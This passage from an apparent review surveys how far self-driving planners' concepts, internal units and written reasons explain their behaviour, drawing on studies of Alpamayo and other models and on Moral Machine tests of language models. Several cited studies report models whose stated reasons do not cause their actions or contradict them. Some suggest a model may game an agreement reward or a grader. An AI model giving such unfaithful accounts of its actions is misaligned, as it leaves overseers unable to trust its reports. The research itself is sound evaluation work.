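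The figures for bicycles are much worse. Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 0.00 and a recall of 0.42. A precision that rounds to 0.00 means that fewer than one in 200 of the bicycles the classifier reports are real, and it also misses more than half of the real ones. If the team measured this on the planner from the track test, which received no information about cyclists, poor results are to be expected, because the classifier could only guess from things that tend to accompany cyclists, such as the road layout.

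This weakens the evidence that made the driver suspicious. The screen would show a low cyclist score for most real cyclists, so a low score alone is little evidence of whether the planner has taken a particular cyclist into account. The driver's suspicion turned out to be right, but anyone who treated every low score as a warning would be alarmed most of the time, and taking reassurance from a high score would almost always be a mistake.

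Poor precision would also make it hard to correct the car through its concepts. Engineers might increase the penalty for "close to cyclist" to give cyclists more room. But more than 199 of every 200 scenes in which the classifier reported a bicycle would contain none, and the car would become needlessly more hesitant in those scenes. The change would also do little for the 58 per cent of bicycles that the classifier misses. The Munich planner's weights are easier to adjust because its risk figures refer to people whom the perception system has detected.

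### How faithful are the explanations?

Tomov writes that the explanations are causally faithful because they directly determine how the car drives, and that "if the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it." But in the company's own cyclist test, the car braked because of a fallback rule, not because a concept in the planner triggered it. The claim can apply only to the planner's choice of trajectory, which the rest of the car may override.

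Within the planner, the claim is partly true by construction. In the main version, R′ receives only the concept scores, so two trajectories with identical scores must get identical rewards. This is an advantage over an explanation that another network generates afterwards. An engineer can also change a score and recompute the reward, as in the example of the stopped vehicle.

But the scores are continuous, so they can carry information that their names don't describe. Suppose "close to cyclist" is 0.02 on an empty road and 0.04 beside a parked van. A person reads both as "no cyclist", while R′ can learn to slow down at 0.04. Researchers call this leakage, and CW-Net's results give some reason to suspect it. CW-Net drives almost exactly like the original planner, with a difference of less than 1 per cent in driving metrics, although many of its labels are wrong most of the time. Either the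 planner needed very little information, or the scores carry more than their labels describe. An engineer could test for leakage by rounding every score to "present" or "absent" and checking how much the driving changes.

Kenny and colleagues also found a fourth case, left out of their main results, in which the concept on the screen did not cause the car's behaviour. This is consistent with the arithmetic in the table, where the highest score was irrelevant.

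Even a perfectly faithful concept score does not show what triggered the concept. In the cone test, an engineer learns that the planner acted as if a vehicle had stopped ahead, but not whether the cause was a shadow, the shape of the track, the car's own speed or something else. To find out, the engineer has to change the scene piece by piece, as Pomerleau did with the grass. CW-Net shortens this search by suggesting what kind of mistake to look for, but only if the mistake fits a concept on its list. A list of driving concepts written in 1992 would not have included "grass in the upper left corner".

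### Concepts without labels

Other researchers let the network's own activity determine the list. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two end-to-end models, GTRS and iPad, that score candidate trajectories much as Motional's planner does. They examined the list of numbers that each model computes for a trajectory just before scoring it. Single entries in such a list are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated patterns. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore used dictionary learning, which rewrites the list as a combination of simpler patterns:

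x ≈ D × z

Here x is the model's list, D is a dictionary of patterns, and z is a second list that gives the strength of each pattern. A small network called a sparse autoencoder is trained to find D and z by reproducing x as closely as possible while using only a few patterns at a time. In the version chosen for GTRS, the dictionary has 256 patterns, of which 64 can be active for any one trajectory.

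The units come without names, so the researchers name them by collecting the scenes in which a unit is most active and looking for something the scenes share. They also group units that tend to be active together, trace a unit's activity back to regions of the camera image, and remove inputs to see which units change. They found units for intersections, straight roads and yellow markings at left turns. Several others were for a car directly ahead, and differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour. The researchers warn that some units don't correspond to any clear concept, and that the maps linking units to image regions can be misleading.

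Removing the rear camera's picture from the input to the planner iPad didn't change any unit's activity. A planner that ignores its rear camera can't use it to detect when a lorry is following too closely for hard braking to be safe. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on the same data have the same problem, because the training doesn't require them to use that camera.

To find out which units affect which decisions, they first estimate each unit's influence on a score:

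influence ≈ (slope of the score with respect to the unit) × (unit's activity − its average activity)

They then take the most influential units, set each to its average value, and run the scoring again. This is a counterfactual test inside the network, and GTRS suits it well because it scores collisions, progress, traffic lights and other factors separately.

The "car ahead" units affected all of these scores, including the one for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard think the model has learned that a car close in front often means a junction with a light. If they are right, GTRS may judge red lights less accurately when there is no car in front. An engineer could test this by erasing the leading car from recordings of red lights. It would have been harder to come up with that test from the driving score or a saliency map.

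### Correcting a car by switching units off

Motzkus and Bernhard also used the dictionary to change how GTRS drives. They picked unit 177, which had a negative influence on several of the scores, and two related units, 59 and 71. They set all three to zero in every scene and measured the effect with NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

| Measure | Dictionary inserted | Three units switched off |
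|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The original model, without a dictionary, scored 0.524 overall, so the fairest measure of the improvement is 0.069 rather than the 0.096 difference between the two columns. That is still a large gain for a change that needs no retraining.

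The car also made about 16 per cent less progress. Motzkus and Bernhard found that it replaced risky, fast trajectories with more moderate ones. Most people would probably accept slower trips for passengers in exchange for more safety for everyone, but nobody chose the size of this trade-off, which resulted from switching off three units. GTRS has a separate score for progress, so engineers might have achieved some of the same effect by giving that score less weight, which would have been easier to explain to a regulator.

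The paper also never establishes what the three units represent. The researchers removed them because they had a bad effect on the scores, so the experiment is a fairly clear example of correcting a planner without explaining it. If unit 177 also prevented a crash in some rare scene, the average score probably wouldn't show it.

Inserting the dictionary itself changes how the model drives. The version they chose preserves more than 99 per cent of the variation in the model's numbers, yet inserting it lowered the driving score by about 5 per cent. Other dictionaries of the same basic type produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552 before anyone switched anything off. The corrected model's 0.593 is above that range, which is encouraging, but engineers who study a model through a dictionary are studying a version that drives slightly differently from the one on the road.

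### How well the units match the road

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 test how far such units can be trusted. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on a planner with a single front camera and edited the camera's images while keeping everything else fixed. When they changed a green light to red, a few units responded strongly and the planned trajectory changed from driving forward to stopping. Adding a stop sign shortened the planned path.

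The researchers then tested whether turning up a unit that responds to a red light, a stop sign or a pedestrian also makes the car brake. The effect went in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation between a unit's response to the edited picture and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. A unit that reliably responds to pedestrians can therefore have little effect on whether the car stops. The researchers checked only the planned trajectories and did not let the altered planner drive.

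The same experiments give a rough idea of what the units mostly represent. The instruction to turn or go straight accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in their activity, the car's recent motion for 24 per cent, and the camera image by itself for 14 per cent. Combinations involving the image accounted for another 18.5 per cent. The four main groups of units corresponded to left turns, right turns, slow driving and fast driving. This is evidence of an organised internal structure, as Gagvani and colleagues say, but engineers already know the route and the speed, and they need to know how the planner treats the pedestrian at the corner.

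In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied driving world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop as well as how to drive. For each type of dictionary, they looked for the single unit whose activity best matched the labelled location of cars, large vehicles, roads or traffic lights in the picture. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 when both are perfect. The averages ranged from 0.17 to 0.35.

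Roads raised those averages considerably. With Tao and colleagues' dictionary, roads scored 0.67 and the other three averaged about 0.24. The comparison also showed that a dictionary can reproduce a model's numbers more accurately but match the labelled scenes less well. Engineers therefore can't just measure reconstruction accuracy, which is easy, instead of checking what the units mean.

Tao and colleagues prevented two simulated crashes. In one scene, they added activity to a group of patterns associated with cars, and the car slowed down and no longer hit a box truck. In the other, they removed a group associated with roads, and the car slowed, changed course and missed a delivery truck. Both edits worked with three different random starting points. But the researchers had searched for edits that worked in these particular scenes, and the change was about ten times as large as the signal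 it altered in the first scene and about two and a half times as large in the second. Edits that large may slow the car even if the group's normal activity has nothing to do with slowing.

The benchmark tests whether units can detect cars, trucks, buses, roads and traffic lights, and whether facts such as which lane a car is in can be read from the models' numbers. It has no test for cyclists or pedestrians.

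## Nvidia's Alpamayo: cars that state their reasons

In 2014 the transport researcher Noah Goodall proposed that an automated car should eventually explain its ethical decisions in ordinary language. This would be the last of three stages. Engineers would begin with moral rules that most people accept, such as that injuries are preferable to deaths. Software would then learn from human judgements about crashes, with the rules as limits. Goodall expected the learned part to become too complex for people to follow, so the car's explanations would help them find and correct its mistakes.

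In 2014, no car could state its reasons. Vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and text and produce language and a trajectory, can now at least give an explanation in words. Nvidia, whose engineers built PilotNet, has published the weights of one family of these models, Alpamayo. Alpamayo writes a sentence instead of showing scores on a screen the way Motional's concept network does.

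### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first version. A vision-language model takes recent images from several cameras and a record of the car's motion, and writes a reasoning trace. The trace is usually a single sentence, for example that the car will move right because a stopped truck blocks the left of its lane. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then sets the car's position for every tenth of a second of the next 6.4 seconds. It starts from random numbers and refines them into accelerations and curves that a real car could follow.

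The paper writes the whole process as one sequence:

[camera images, past motion, reason, trajectory]

The model computes each item from everything before it. The decoder can therefore use the stated reason as well as the images and the motion, but nothing in the design forces it to use the reason.

Training needs millions of example sentences. Nvidia's team found that earlier collections contained many vague recommendations to be cautious and irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. Some sentences also cited events the driver could not yet have seen, because the labelers had watched the whole clip. In Nvidia's collection, called Chain of Causation, each sentence must link a specific decision to something visible before it was made. Software wrote most of these sentences, with some human checking. Nobody asked the drivers for their reasons, so each sentence is an informed guess about why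 the driver acted.

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce both the sentence and the human's trajectory. Reinforcement learning then scores the model on a larger AI model's rating of its reasoning, how well its trajectory matches the stated reason, and the quality of the trajectory itself.

Nvidia reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 per cent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. Reinforcement learning raised the score for reasoning quality by 45 per cent and the score for agreement between reason and action by 37 per cent. The model also drove a real car in a city, taking 99 milliseconds for each plan.

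Nvidia has since renamed the first model Alpamayo 1, followed it with Alpamayo 1.5, and released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026. According to Nvidia's fact sheet *LLM Info*, Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million reasoning traces. On Nvidia's own simulator, the three models score 0.73, 1.37 and 1.50. All three are too large to run on a car's computer, so developers use them to train smaller models. Nvidia expected the first production cars with these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

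The newest Alpamayo model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, is meant to run in the car. Nvidia introduced it on 10 November in *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). The Chinese technology site Leiphone, in *英伟达博客发声* (2026), reports a gain of 48.9 per cent in simulated driving.

Nvidia promises in its fact sheet that the written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". That is close to what Goodall wanted, if the written reasons are the real reasons for the car's decisions.

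### Producing an action and accompanying it

Suppose a car slows for a crosswalk and the model writes that it is stopping for the pedestrian. The decoder may have used that sentence to plan the stop. Or it may have planned the stop directly from the images, while the language part of the model separately described the same scene. A passenger would see the same sentence and the same stop either way.

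Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that selected the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For instance, learning to write about pedestrians might improve the network's perception of them, and the car would then drive better even if the decoder didn't use the text. Nvidia's 12 per cent figure is evidence that the reasoning is functional, but it doesn't show that any particular sentence is faithful.

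A counterfactual test can show whether the model's stated reason controls the car's planned path. Say the car is travelling at 30 km/h and the crosswalk is 15 metres ahead. The model writes that it will stop for the pedestrian, and the planned path ends after 15 metres. An engineer then replaces that sentence with one saying that the way is clear and the car should keep its speed, leaves the images and the motion record unchanged, and runs the decoder again. At 30 km/h, the car would travel about 53 metres in the 6.4 seconds the plan covers. If the new path is 53 metres long, the sentence determined the path. If it still ends after 15 metres, the decoder relied on other information. A path of 25 metres would mean that the sentence had some influence but the images had more.

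The engineer also has to allow for the fact that any change of wording may disturb a neural network a little. The remedy is to run the decoder a third time with a harmless paraphrase, such as one saying that the car will halt for the person crossing, and subtract:

effect of meaning = (shift after changing the meaning) − (shift after changing only the wording)

If the false sentence moves the path by 1 metre on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.4, the change in meaning accounts for the other 0.6 metres. Researchers had already inserted mistakes into the written reasoning of text-only language models to see whether the final answer changed. A car's path is more informative than whether an answer changed, because the path can shift by any amount.

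### Better driving without better reasons

If Alpamayo drove according to its reasons, we would expect the reasons to improve when the driving does. Foutter and colleagues tested this on 200 scenes, using versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons, and which reasons fitted what the camera showed. The researchers then compared the two planned paths with the path the human driver took.

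Steering improved most reliably where the later version also gave the better reason. But it also improved in scenes where both reasons were wrong, and in some where the earlier version's reason was better. Speed control improved about equally whether or not the reasons fitted the scene, as long as the two versions gave similar reasons. Foutter and colleagues call the link inconclusive, which is fair given one annotator and 200 scenes split into several groups. The comparison also can't establish causation. But it undermines the assumption that training a model to drive better will also make it explain itself better.

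Comparisons across models support the same conclusion. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones on 7,285 questions about what causes a car to act as it does. At a junction, for example, a car proceeds because the light is green, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb would affect its choice only by stepping out, and a car parked at the side is irrelevant. The models' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of their trajectories (−0.1). The model with the best trajectories came seventh on the questions.

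Good driving also doesn't seem to require written reasons. In November the research group KE:SAI released a camera-only driving network with 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Alpamayo 1.5. The group's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) reports that, after a day of training on a single machine, the network scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in Nvidia's simulator.

### What happens when the sentence changes

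Chembu and colleagues also ran a version of the pedestrian test, but only on four of the thirteen models and in one scene, where a car accelerates through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five false versions: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red and the car must brake, the car should speed up, it should turn left, and it should turn right. A decoder that used the text would produce five clearly different paths.

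Alpamayo 1.5 produced nearly the same path each time, whether it had both the camera images and the motion record, only one of them, or neither. Deleting the reasoning also made no visible difference as long as the model had both inputs. OpenREAD, the other driving model in this test, ignored the false reasons while it had images but began to follow them once the images were removed. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is ornamental. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one scene, especially an unusually easy one in which the light was plainly green.

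A larger experiment found that the stated reasons had some influence on the planned path. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the reasons given by four models and subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, as in the formula above. The table gives the average shift of the planned path, in metres, for the three models they tested on 349 events from Nvidia's public driving data. The last row shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

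| Change | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.219 | 0.005 | 0.667 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.027 | 0.098 | 0.440 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.070 | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.483 | 0.639 | 0.261 |
| Negate the decision ("the path ahead is clear") | 0.101 | 0.600 | 0.037 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 | 3.28 | 2.58 |

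Negating Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision moved its path by 0.6 metres on average and the end of the path by about 2 metres. The text therefore clearly affects the path, but blanking the cameras moved the path more than five times as far. Since these figures are averages, the text may have mattered a lot in a few events and hardly at all in the rest.

The two studies are probably compatible. An average over 349 events will include ambiguous scenes, where a sentence can change the decision, whereas a green light is much less ambiguous. Manalu and colleagues' result is better evidence of how Alpamayo 1.5 usually behaves, because they used many more scenes, repeated each run with three random starting points and controlled for wording.

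In the top row of the table, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed its path no more than rewording it did. So a false reason can push the plan off course, but removing the true one makes little difference, presumably because the decoder can already get the same information from the images. AutoVLA's path, by contrast, changed most when the text was deleted or replaced with filler, and much less when the text gave a different instruction. Its decoder seems to depend on having some text in that position, and only slightly on the text's content. ORION behaved similarly when the researchers tested it on 799 scenes from another collection. A different instruction had no more effect than a paraphrase.

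In an earlier study that Manalu and colleagues describe, Song and colleagues trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that planning could stay strong without it. They drew a harsher conclusion, suggesting that the reasoning is a by-product of planning and doesn't help cause the action. But comparing differently trained models can't establish that for any one of them, so editing the written reasoning of a finished model is the better test.

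### Whether the sentence fits the manoeuvre

A reason that doesn't cause an action might still describe it accurately, and engineers could then at least use it to predict what the car is about to do. To test this, Manalu and colleagues took scenes in which a model's stated reason for a manoeuvre was an object, such as a stopped truck. They used image-editing software to remove the object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view. They discarded edits that left a trace, such as the glow of a removed car's tail lights, and ended up with 157 edited cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo 1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

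In all of these cases, the new sentence no longer mentioned the missing object, which shows that the models don't just repeat standard phrases. The trajectories were less reliable. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to move right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, it wrote that it would move left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

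The researchers then took unedited scenes in which a model's output described a move to the left or right, and checked whether the planned path ended on that side. It did in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo 1, which is no better than chance. For AutoVLA, it did in 187 of 202 scenes from one collection and 66 of 74 from the other.

The Alpamayo figures may exaggerate the problem. Many of these models' sentences describe a small shift within the lane. If the road bends right, a car that moves half a metre to the left will still end up far to the right of where it was pointing, and the test will record a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, which suggests that its sentences mostly described turns. Turns are much easier to score. A fairer test for Alpamayo would measure the car's shift relative to the lane.

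In one collection, AutoVLA kept to its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes, yet negating its stated decision moved its path less than 2 centimetres more than paraphrasing it did. An engineer could use the text to predict a turn, but would be wrong to say that the text explains it. The invented planner that widened its gap to cyclists according to its own speed showed a similar difference between prediction and explanation.

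The worst mismatches involve hazards. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 real scenes. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to the cyclist but then steered without slowing down. Another model, which the researchers had trained only to match human paths, wrote that it needed to slow down but sped up.

### Rewarding agreement

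Nvidia already rewards Alpamayo when its stated reason agrees with its trajectory. But a model can earn that reward either by learning to act on the reason it has written or by learning to write reasons that suit the action it was going to take anyway. Both earn the same score, though only the first makes the reason faithful.

The edits are weak evidence of which of these happened. According to Manalu and colleagues, the published Alpamayo 1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path six times as far as Alpamayo 1's. Reinforcement learning may well have tied the plan more closely to the text. But Nvidia also made Alpamayo 1.5 able to follow written navigation instructions, which would teach a decoder to respond to words, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

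Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement made Alpamayo 1.5 worse at answering causal questions, because it penalises any reasoning that doesn't lead to ordinary driving, including correct reasoning about unusual situations. Alpamayo answered 36.9 per cent of their causal questions correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for the general-purpose model they use as its starting point. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from trajectories, scored only 2.3 points below its own starting point. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is a guess based on three models. Guessing at random would have scored 45.8 per cent, so Alpamayo's result probably also includes answers in a form that the scoring software couldn't read and counted as wrong.

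Foutter and colleagues try to reward the whole chain of reasoning instead of its last step. Their planner writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as yielding, before it produces a trajectory. A separate model called Pinocchio, which they call a critic, checks five links:

- whether the description fits the camera image
- whether the justification follows from the description
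- whether the manoeuvre follows from the justification
- whether the trajectory carries out the manoeuvre
- whether the trajectory also fits the justification

For each link, Pinocchio estimates the probability c that the two parts are consistent. Leaving out a term for correct formatting, the reward is

reward = −(average distance from the human's path) + (sum of log c over the five links)

A link with c = 0.9 has a penalty of 0.1 and one with c = 0.1 has a penalty of 2.3, so a single glaring contradiction outweighs many small doubts. The planner can't offset that penalty by writing well elsewhere.

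Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a sample of 100 traces, Gemini's labels matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the links. The researchers then trained several copies of their planner with different rewards. All the training scenes came from the United States, and the researchers tested the copies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

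| Training | All five links consistent | Trajectory fits justification | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.12 m |
| Reward for path only | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.17 m |
| Reward from a general AI judge | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.28 m |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.32 m |

Compared with rewarding the path alone, Pinocchio raised full consistency by 18 percentage points and increased the path error by about 4 per cent. Many engineers would accept that trade-off, but nearly four in ten traces still have at least one broken link. Gemini also graded the final results, so the planner may partly have learned to produce output that Gemini rates highly.

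On the 66 scenes with added hazards, the Pinocchio-trained planner gave a suitable reason and a matching trajectory in five (7.6 per cent), compared with three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times better. None of the models was trained on AI-generated images, which may account for some of the failures, but these rates are too low for anyone to rely on any of the models to explain what it does in an emergency.

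### What tests of behaviour can't settle

Foutter and colleagues prove that if a planner acts through its text, a perfect critic will find every link consistent. But passing every check doesn't prove that a planner acts through its text, because it could compute its trajectory without using the text and still write a consistent explanation alongside.

Editing the text is a more direct test of cause, but it also has a weakness. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Nvidia researchers, accepts that a planner may ignore a convincing explanation and recommends testing for this by intervention. It adds that the edited text must remain plausible for the scene. If the text reports a red light when the light is obviously green, the model faces a situation that its training never covered. If the path then doesn't change, the decoder may never use the text,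 or it may normally use the text but rightly override it when the cameras flatly contradict it. Alpamayo 1.5 was insensitive to the edits even without images, which counts against the second explanation, but driving without images is an even stranger situation for the model.

Tang and colleagues also warn against expecting every change in the stated reason to shift the car's path by a set amount. "Yield" and "slow down" may lead to the same path on an empty street. A sensible test would check whether the type of manoeuvre changes when the new reason requires it, which an average shift in metres doesn't show.

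### Forcing the action through the words

Engineers could avoid these doubts by building a planner that has to act on what it writes. In the ideal version that Foutter and colleagues describe, each step receives only the step before it:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → trajectory

If the decoder received only the word "yield", that word would have to be the cause of the path it planned. But the decoder couldn't find the crosswalk. It needs distances and lane edges to plan a path, and a short sentence doesn't contain them. If engineers also give it the images, it can again plan a path without using the words.

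Alpamayo 2 Super can output short labels such as "yield" or "change lanes", and Nvidia suggests that a conventional planner could take them as instructions. Under this compromise, the label would determine what kind of manoeuvre the car makes, and an engineer could find it in the log. The network's reasons for choosing that label would remain as obscure as before. Many moral choices in driving are also too fine for a label to capture. "Pass the cyclist", for example, could mean leaving a gap of 90 centimetres or 1.5 metres.

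A more serious objection is that a car that follows its own text can crash if the text is wrong. Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) show that the text does affect the plans of *GridDriver*, a planner from the Munich University of Applied Sciences that can write its explanation before it plans. They inserted the sentence "Road ahead is free" in 879 scenes. Over the next three seconds, the version that also received the car's own speed and motion planned to travel 0.64 metres further when the road was free, and 0.55 metres further when it was blocked. A false warning about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.49 metres, almost exactly as much as a warning about a real one. By the pedestrian test, GridDriver's reasons are more faithful than AutoVLA's, but it would be safer for the car to check them against its cameras.

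Speed makes this harder in a real vehicle. On a graphics card like those in the team's research car, GridDriver needs about 33 milliseconds to plan a path and 153 to finish a sentence. The car can't wait for the sentence, so on the road the software plans first and explains afterwards. This means the text on the screen can't have caused the path it describes, even though the same network follows its text in the laboratory.

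### The sentence as evidence

Nvidia suggests that engineers can use the reasoning traces to work out whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action. This is plausible for perception, because when Manalu and colleagues erased an object, the traces stopped mentioning it. A trace that names a cyclist is therefore fair evidence that the network had detected one. If the car then hit the cyclist, the engineers would have good reason to look for the fault in the planning. The trace would also help the cyclist's lawyer, since the company would find it hard to argue that the car had no information about the victim.

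The same sentence is poor evidence of why the car acted as it did. To find out why, an engineer has to replay the scene, remove the cyclist from the images, negate the sentence and compare the paths. This requires the original images, the motion record, the exact software version and the random numbers the decoder started from. A court that receives only the text can't ask for any of these tests, so requiring manufacturers to store only the text would achieve little. With the full record, a court could learn more about the car's decision than about a human driver's, because nobody can replay a human decision.

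Engineers also have to run these tests on the model that was in the car. Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 are teacher models, and a smaller model trained to copy a teacher's paths and sentences may connect the two differently, or not at all. If the teacher passed the pedestrian test, that would not show that the smaller model would pass too.

Alpamayo's explanations can leave out things that matter as much as what they include. The system gives one reason for one manoeuvre, and in ordinary traffic it often says only that the car is keeping its lane because nothing needs attention. A car can give this reason while leaving a cyclist 90 centimetres of space. Nor could a manufacturer show that its car obeys the German ban on weighing people by age or sex by offering a million reasoning traces that mention neither. The labels in the training data would hardly ever have mentioned them, so the traces would look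 the same whether or not a pedestrian's age had affected the car's path.

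## Language models answering crash dilemmas

Driving models like Alpamayo start out as general-purpose language models. Before engineers train such a model on driving, it learns from an enormous amount of text that nobody chose for driving, including news reports, novels and arguments about right and wrong, and it can already answer moral questions. Some researchers use general-purpose models without training them on driving at all. *DrivingBench* (2026) had such models drive a Toyota Corolla around an empty car park at less than 3 metres per second, while a safety driver kept a foot on the brake.

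A car built on a language model might inherit moral tendencies that came from neither its engineers' code nor the driving data they recorded. To look for such tendencies, researchers have asked language models hundreds of thousands of times whom a car with failed brakes should kill.

### The Moral Machine survey

Most of the questions come from the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories. In a typical dilemma, a driverless car that stays on course will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves into a barrier, it will kill the man, woman and boy inside. The visitor clicks the outcome they prefer.

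Each group has one to five members, and the characters include athletes, executives, homeless people, dogs and cats. The software varies nine factors: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, fit or unfit, high or low status, women or men, pedestrians or passengers, legal or illegal crossing, and staying on course or swerving.

To isolate one factor, Awad and colleagues calculate its average marginal component effect. For age, this is

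effect of youth = (share of young groups spared) − (share of elderly groups spared)

An effect of 1 means that people always spare the young, −1 that they always spare the elderly, and 0 that age makes no difference on average. The software sets the other factors at random, so the young are passengers as often as the elderly are, and the effects of those factors cancel out. In this invented example, the young group crosses legally in half of the dilemmas and on a red signal in the other half.

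| | Dilemmas | Young spared | Elderly spared | Effect of youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young cross legally | 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Young cross on red | 500 | 295 | 205 | 0.18 |
| All | 1,000 | 745 | 255 | 0.49 |

The real worldwide figure for age is also 0.49, so people spared the young about three times in four. An average like this can hide large differences between situations, as it does in the example, where an engineer who knew only the average would predict both rows badly.

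The other two strong preferences were for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer. Visitors only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Preferences varied between countries, which fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. A southern cluster, mostly Latin American, had a stronger preference for women and a weaker one for humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

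The visitors volunteered for the survey and knew for certain who would die. Their answers also don't establish what is right. A car that followed those answers would save the young over the old, which German law forbids.

### The same dilemmas for language models

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) put up to 50,000 text versions of the dilemmas to each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Like people, most of the models favored humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but often more consistently. GPT-4's effect sizes for both preferences were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people, which means that GPT-4 spared the larger group at least 95 times in 100, while people did so about 80 times.

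Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the comparison to 52 models, giving most of them 10,000 or 50,000 dilemmas. They summarised each model by its distance from human preferences:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m₁ to m₉ are the model's nine effects and h₁ to h₉ are the human ones. The distances ranged from 0.6 for a version of GPT-4 to 2.0 for two small models in Google's Gemma 2 family.

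A program that chose at random would have an effect of 0 for every factor, which puts it roughly 1.1 from the human figures in the paper. Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2, was therefore no closer to people than random choice, and the GPT-4o models, at 0.9 to 1.0, were only a little closer. But GPT-4o mostly favored the same side as people did, only too strongly. Two models can therefore be equally far from human preferences and make very different choices, so an engineer needs all nine effects to tell them apart.

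New versions of a model sometimes moved closer to people and sometimes further away.

| Model | Earlier version | Distance | Later version | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 3 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 3 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 3 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 2.0 |

The most alarming change was between two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In choices between pedestrians and passengers, version 001 spared the passengers about 85 times in 100, and version 002 spared them about 15 times (effects of −0.7 and +0.7 in favor of pedestrians). An update also introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, but Waymo's engineers could trace that fault to a particular rule.

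Larger language models tend to judge crash dilemmas more like people do. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human judgments is proportional to model size to the power of −0.10. A model with ten times as many parameters is about 21 per cent closer, and halving the distance takes roughly a thousand times as many. Size accounts for only about half of the variation, and the small models differ most from one another. This is a problem for carmakers, because a car's computer can run only fairly small models. Small models came closer to human judgments when they reasoned at length before answering, but a car has no time for that before a crash.

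### How much the wording matters

The results for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. The model was among the closest to people in Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto's study. But when Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) put 6,500 Moral Machine dilemmas to it in ten languages for *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, it preferred to save fewer people over more, and pets over humans. On the scale above, that would put it about 2.0 from people instead of 0.7. GPT-3.5 also leaned towards saving fewer people, the reverse of what Takemoto had found.

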